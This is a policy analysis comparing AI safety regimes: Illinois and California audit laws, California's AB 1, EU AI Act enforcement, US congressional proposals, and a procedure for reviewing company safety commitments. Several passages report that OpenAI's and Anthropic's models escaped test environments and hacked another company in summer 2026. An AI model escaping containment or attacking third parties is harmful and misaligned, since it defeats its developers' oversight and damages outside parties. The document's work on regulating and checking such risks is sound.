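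A law can take away a company's power to end audits after a bad result, as Illinois's audit rule will from 2028. But auditors there will check each company against its own standards, so a company that ran eleven of the twelve strong tests it promised for the year would fail, even though one that promised a single weak test and ran it on time would pass. The audits will therefore help establish whether a company followed its framework, but will show much less about whether the framework was adequate.

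California may go further. Its existing audit law, SB 813, does not require developers to hire an auditor. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would put evaluators inside large developers and let the state assign them. The bill still has to pass both houses of the legislature and get the governor's signature, and legislators may change it a lot before then.

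According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, the strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report critical incidents, including escapes like those of summer 2026, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. In *RTFB* (2026), a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz adds that AB 1 would lower California's compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU uses.

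Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services act on evaluators' findings by ordering a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act would override state rules on AI model development for three years, which could block parts of AB 1 even if California passes it.

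Embedded evaluators have a big advantage over yearly auditors because they can see a decision while the company can still change it. A yearly auditor might first examine a February release the following January, after millions of people have used the model for eleven months. However, evaluators who work beside the same engineers every day may come to share their views. The state could counter this by rotating evaluators between companies every year or two, but it would need enough qualified people, and they would know one company's secrets when they moved to a competitor. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

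### A procedure for reviewers

A government can start checking whether companies keep their commitments without waiting for a law like AB 1. An official or outside reviewer could begin with public documents and add internal evidence as companies or legislators grant access.

The reviewer should start by archiving every version of each company's framework, with its date, and any model cards or other documents containing the company's promises. Companies won't reliably do this themselves. Wang and colleagues found that they often withdraw documents from their websites or place them several layers deep. The reviewer should then list each promise in the framework, with its deadline, and ask the company to reword any that outsiders can't check.

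When a company changes its framework, it should mark each altered promise as stronger, weaker or merely clearer, and give a reason. A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, is a useful model. It sets out the changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The reviewer should check the company's labels against the archived text and examine the timing closely. A company that raises a threshold a week before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one needs a much better explanation than one that makes the same change with no release planned.

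To find out whether staff follow the framework, the reviewer has to look at actual decisions. A company makes only a few major releases a year, so the reviewer can check when the test results arrived for each one, who approved the release, who objected and how the company handled the objection. Smaller decisions, such as whether to dismiss a warning from a monitoring system, may number in the thousands, so the reviewer should draw a random sample instead of letting the company pick examples. If staff mishandle 5% of warnings, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one mishandled case, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Because even a clean sample of 60 can't rule out rare failures, the reviewer should also talk to staff who raised concerns.

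The published findings should classify each promise as kept, broken or lacking enough evidence to judge. The last category is there so that reviewers don't treat silence as proof of misconduct, and a company that keeps appearing in it will have to explain why. The reviewer should also disclose who paid for the work, what access the company gave and what kind of information the company redacted. As with framework scores, the company should be able to correct factual errors but not veto the findings. If the evidence has to stay secret, a government office should receive the full version, so that at least one party outside the company and its evaluator can check the reasoning.

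The reviewer's response should depend on how serious the problem is. For a late report or a missing date, the reviewer only needs to ask the company privately to fix it within two weeks, and can publish the failure if the company ignores the request. The reviewer should report a broken safety promise or a misleading statement to whoever enforces the law, which in California is the Attorney General. SaferAI notes that it is still legally unclear there what would count as violating a company's own framework, so the reviewer should quote the exact promise and attach the evidence. If a dangerous model is already running without the safeguards the company promised, the reviewer should tell the authorities the same day and let the company comment afterwards.

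## Choosing between voluntary commitments and binding rules

A reviewer can show that a company has broken a promise, but holding the company accountable usually requires a law. The EU has such a law for the most capable models and has had the power to enforce it since August 2026.

### How the EU rules work

The EU AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, Article 55 gives its provider four extra duties. The provider must:

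1. evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies;
4. protect the model and the hardware behind it from attackers.

Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework left out manipulation and fundamental rights, so companies can't just submit their existing documents.

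Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough, or who inside the company should decide on a release. The Code of Practice supplies this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It also agrees to report to the AI Office on each model, assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company, and report incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

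The company must send the Office its full framework within five business days of adopting it. It only has to publish a summary, and only where that would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

The duties in the Act are binding, but signing the Code is optional. Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign, but it still has to meet every duty that applies to its models. A company that doesn't sign must show the Office what it does instead, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's, point by point. The European Commission warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work.

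The Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, so they benefit from knowing fairly precisely what it will look at. The Commission also said it would treat new signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every measure. Signing doesn't protect a company from fines, though. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to prove compliance in another way.

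The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories signed the whole Code. Eleven haven't signed any part of it, including Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and the three Chinese companies, though some may not offer a model in Europe that the safety duties cover.

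The list of signatories was longer at first, with 26 companies within weeks of the Code's publication, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

### What the AI Office can do and what it has done

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for another year, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine the company. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market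 access* points out.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. If a month of extra testing would cost that company €50 million, a 9% chance of the full fine for skipping it would make the testing worthwhile. Actual fines would probably be much lower, so the chance of being fined would need to be higher.

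The Office started by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

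The EU AI Office faced its first hard case after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out hacks in summer 2026. The Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

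OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the European Commission. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it hadn't opened a formal investigation or fined either company.

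The Act may not cover these incidents. Legal experts doubted in October that the Office could act, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a model that attacks another company does the same damage whether or not its developer has released it. But a court might focus more on the wording of the exemption. If the companies won, the EU's safety duties would largely not apply during the period when a new model is furthest ahead of anything the public has seen.

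### The three systems compared

| | Seoul commitments | State disclosure laws | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Each company | Each company, on topics that the law lists | Legislators wrote the duties and experts wrote the Code. Each company writes its framework to fit them. |
| Who sees it | The public, except for details the company withholds | The public sees frameworks. Officials also get confidential reports. | The AI Office sees the full framework. The public may see only a summary. |
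| Who judges whether it is adequate | The company | In California, nobody. Illinois's auditors will check compliance with the company's own standards. | The AI Office, with advice from a panel of 60 independent experts |
| Penalty | Damage to reputation | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| How fast it can change | A company can rewrite its framework at any time | A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. Changing the law takes a new bill. | The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years. Changing the Act takes new EU legislation. |

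A single duty, such as saying who may halt a release, can show how the three systems differ in practice. Google is a good example because it signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole Code. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that it was still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

Under the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assign roles and responsibilities for managing risk. It can keep that promise without telling anyone whether a safety committee can overrule the chief executive, and no official has the job of asking.

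California's law requires large developers to publish how they govern risk internally. A sentence such as "senior leaders review the test results before each release" might satisfy this requirement, and the Attorney General could then act only if the company released a model without that review. The institute stopped collecting evidence five months after the law took effect, and its reviewers still couldn't tell who could stop a release at Google DeepMind.

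Signatories to the EU's Code agree to set out who is responsible for risk, from the board down to the teams that do the work, so the AI Office should have Google's account of this. If it is vague, the Office can ask which post can halt a release and whether anyone can override that decision. But the public may never see the reply, and the Code doesn't require companies to give anyone a veto over the chief executive.

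A government could require companies to state publicly who can stop a release, as California does, and give a regulator the power to ask for a clearer answer, as the EU does. This would add almost no work for companies, since each must already know who that is.

### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary commitments can produce results quickly. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Companies can also extend their frameworks as they learn about new dangers, as Google DeepMind did by adding manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. However, the law probably contributed to this progress. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

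Bengio and colleagues warn that a law written too early can also lock in measures that don't work. The dispute over the research exemption shows how a law can become outdated. The EU's legislators wrote the exemption before an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory and attacked another company, and the Office now has to fit these events into the law's categories.

The EU can sometimes change a law quickly, though. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. By August 2026, the EU had used it to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. Politicians can amend the Act within a year when they want to, but here they did so to delay duties rather than to respond to a new danger. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Omnibus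 left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

Binding rules also need a regulator with enough skilled staff. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and others argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Even if it can impose large fines, an understaffed office may collect documents that nobody has time to question.

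Enforcement can be slow even when the regulator is paying attention. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and the Commission might open a formal case in December or January. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. The US government acted much faster when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, but it gave no detailed reasons. Some of the EU's delay comes from letting companies respond before it punishes them.

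### The case for binding rules

The main argument for a law is that caution costs a company more when its rivals don't take the same care. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $50 million in lost sales if its rivals release their models on time, but only $5 million if everyone waits. The developer might be willing to pay $5 million but not $50 million. A law that makes every company wait would cut the cost by 90% in this example, and no company would have to trust its rivals to wait.

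The companies' behaviour supports this argument. Several weakened their promises to pause, mostly because of competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But none of the companies promised to go first, and the Future of Life Institute found that each offer depended on leading companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

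A national law can solve only part of this problem. An American law could make OpenAI and Anthropic wait for each other, but it couldn't make a Chinese company wait for either. Foreign companies must follow the EU's rules to sell there, but how strong a reason they have to comply depends on how much of their revenue comes from Europe.

A law can also let a government require answers that companies would rather not give. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to include in their published accounts of the summer's hacks. When the AI Office found those accounts insufficient, it could ask its own questions and fine a company that refused to reply. Under voluntary commitments, a government can ask the same questions, but the company can decline to answer.

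Companies increasingly say they want legislation. Newsweek reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in December 2026 that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" the following year. An endorsement like this makes it harder to argue that every binding rule would be unbearable for the industry. But it doesn't prove that a particular law is good, because a company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

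### Mistral's last place

Critics of the EU's approach can point to Mistral, the leading European developer. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral 0.33 out of 4.3, the lowest score of nine companies, and called the contrast with the EU's leading role in regulation "European dissonance".

This is weak evidence about whether the Act works. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could investigate or fine anyone. The Act also covers Anthropic, which came first, so comparing the two companies doesn't show how regulated companies differ from unregulated ones. Index scores depend mostly on what companies publish, but the Code lets companies send their frameworks to the Office privately, so Mistral might have a decent framework that the institute's reviewers never saw.

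The result is weak evidence that a duty without enforcement has limited effect on a company's public conduct. By June, the Act's duties had applied for ten months and Mistral still hadn't published a framework, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to publish one. The reviewers thought regulation had helped in China, where they attributed the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai largely to the regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership.

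The 2026 scores will be more useful as a baseline. If the Act works, companies should improve more on subjects it regulates, such as testing for dangerous abilities, than on subjects it mostly leaves alone, such as support for outside research. New York's law will take effect in January 2027, so researchers will struggle to separate its influence from the EU's. The clearest evidence might come from the few companies that sell in Europe but fall below the American thresholds.

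### What the US Congress is considering

The US has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

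Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. This gives companies a lot of freedom, but they might struggle to predict what would get a model blocked. Anthropic made a similar complaint when the government restricted its models in June.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A check at release wouldn't by itself have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

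The SAFE AI Act deals with such cases more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

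The draft Great American AI Act takes the opposite approach to the states and would override their laws on model development for three years. It has bipartisan sponsors, but they hadn't formally introduced it by early December. The public would lose state protections while models may change a great deal. Overriding state law would be easier to defend if the federal rules were at least as strict and the regulator were ready to enforce them from the first day.

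Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, as Uuk notes, so the new Congress may be keener to act. But President Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI and could veto any of these proposals.

### Two blueprints for a federal law

OpenAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, have each published a plan for a federal law. Both want published frameworks, independent checks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and neither wants a general safe harbour. They disagree mainly about who should make the final decision.

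OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because of a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

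Under the plan OpenAI published in June 2026, a developer could still release a model that CAISI had called dangerous, though doing so would be embarrassing. Congress could also weaken the system without repealing it, since an underfunded CAISI would miss more deadlines. The plan predates the Hugging Face hack. Its proposed duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", and a company could argue that this excludes a research model in an internal test.

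ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes giving the government much more authority. Its plan covers companies that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their frameworks, and each company would name an officer responsible for carrying out its framework. Government examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually help with the first check but never take over the second.

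ARI would also let senior officials halt a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of ongoing or imminent severe harm. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to ask a court by the third day to extend the restrictions on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days in June.

ARI's standards could become stricter but could never allow a lower margin of safety than before. This would prevent the kind of backtracking that companies have done on their own promises. However, a regulator might hesitate to adopt a promising but uncertain standard that would be hard to undo. ARI partly addresses this by ending the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

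ARI's plan is stronger on the central question, because a public warning may not stop a company that expects to make billions from a model. OpenAI's advice to build up CAISI's staff before giving it new duties is also sensible, because examiners who can't understand a model's test results would give the public false confidence, however much legal power they had.

### When to make a promise binding

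A government can leave some practices voluntary, make others compulsory, and announce in advance which events would lead it to move a practice from one group to the other. Outsiders should be able to observe these events, so that companies know what to expect and ministers can't easily pretend that nothing has happened. The table lists five possible events.

| Sign | Position in December 2026 | What to make binding |
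|---|---|---|
| A company still has no published framework a year after it promised one | Mistral and Zhipu had none in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline | Publishing a framework |
| Two or more leading companies weaken the same promise because of competitors | This has happened with promises to pause | A common rule on when to stop |
| Officials learn of a serious incident from the press or a company blog | This happened with the Hugging Face hack | Reporting any escape from a test environment |
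| A company refuses evidence that an auditor needs, or ends an audit after criticism | Anthropic gave METR deep access, but much of the public evidence was redacted | Audits that the company can't cancel |
| Most companies already follow a practice and outsiders can check it | Most frameworks describe how the company decides whether to release a model | The practice itself, including the post that makes the decision |

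The first four signs show that voluntary commitments have failed in some way. The fifth shows that a rule would add little burden, because most companies would only have to keep doing what they already do. A government has the strongest case for a law when a voluntary commitment has failed at a few companies but works well at the others, as with publishing a framework.

By these tests, governments that still rely on voluntary commitments should already require the largest developers to publish frameworks and report escapes. A common rule on when to stop is just as urgent but much harder to write, because experts disagree about how to measure some dangers. A legislature could start with a narrower rule that forbids a company from releasing a model above its own published threshold until an outside evaluator has confirmed that the promised safeguards work. Detailed testing methods change too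 quickly for a statute, so they should stay in a code that experts can revise every year or two.

Governments also need to allow for delay. The EU's duties took effect a year before anyone could enforce them, and most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. If the computing power used to train frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold in 18 months. A government that waits for a catastrophe before drafting a bill will therefore be regulating much more powerful models than the one that caused the harm. Instead, a government could draft the bill now and have the legislature pass it, with each duty taking effect when an independent body confirms that one of the signs has appeared.

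The same body should check whether existing duties are still useful. If officials have received quarterly reports for three years and never used one to ask a question, order a change or warn another company, they should either start using the reports or drop the requirement.
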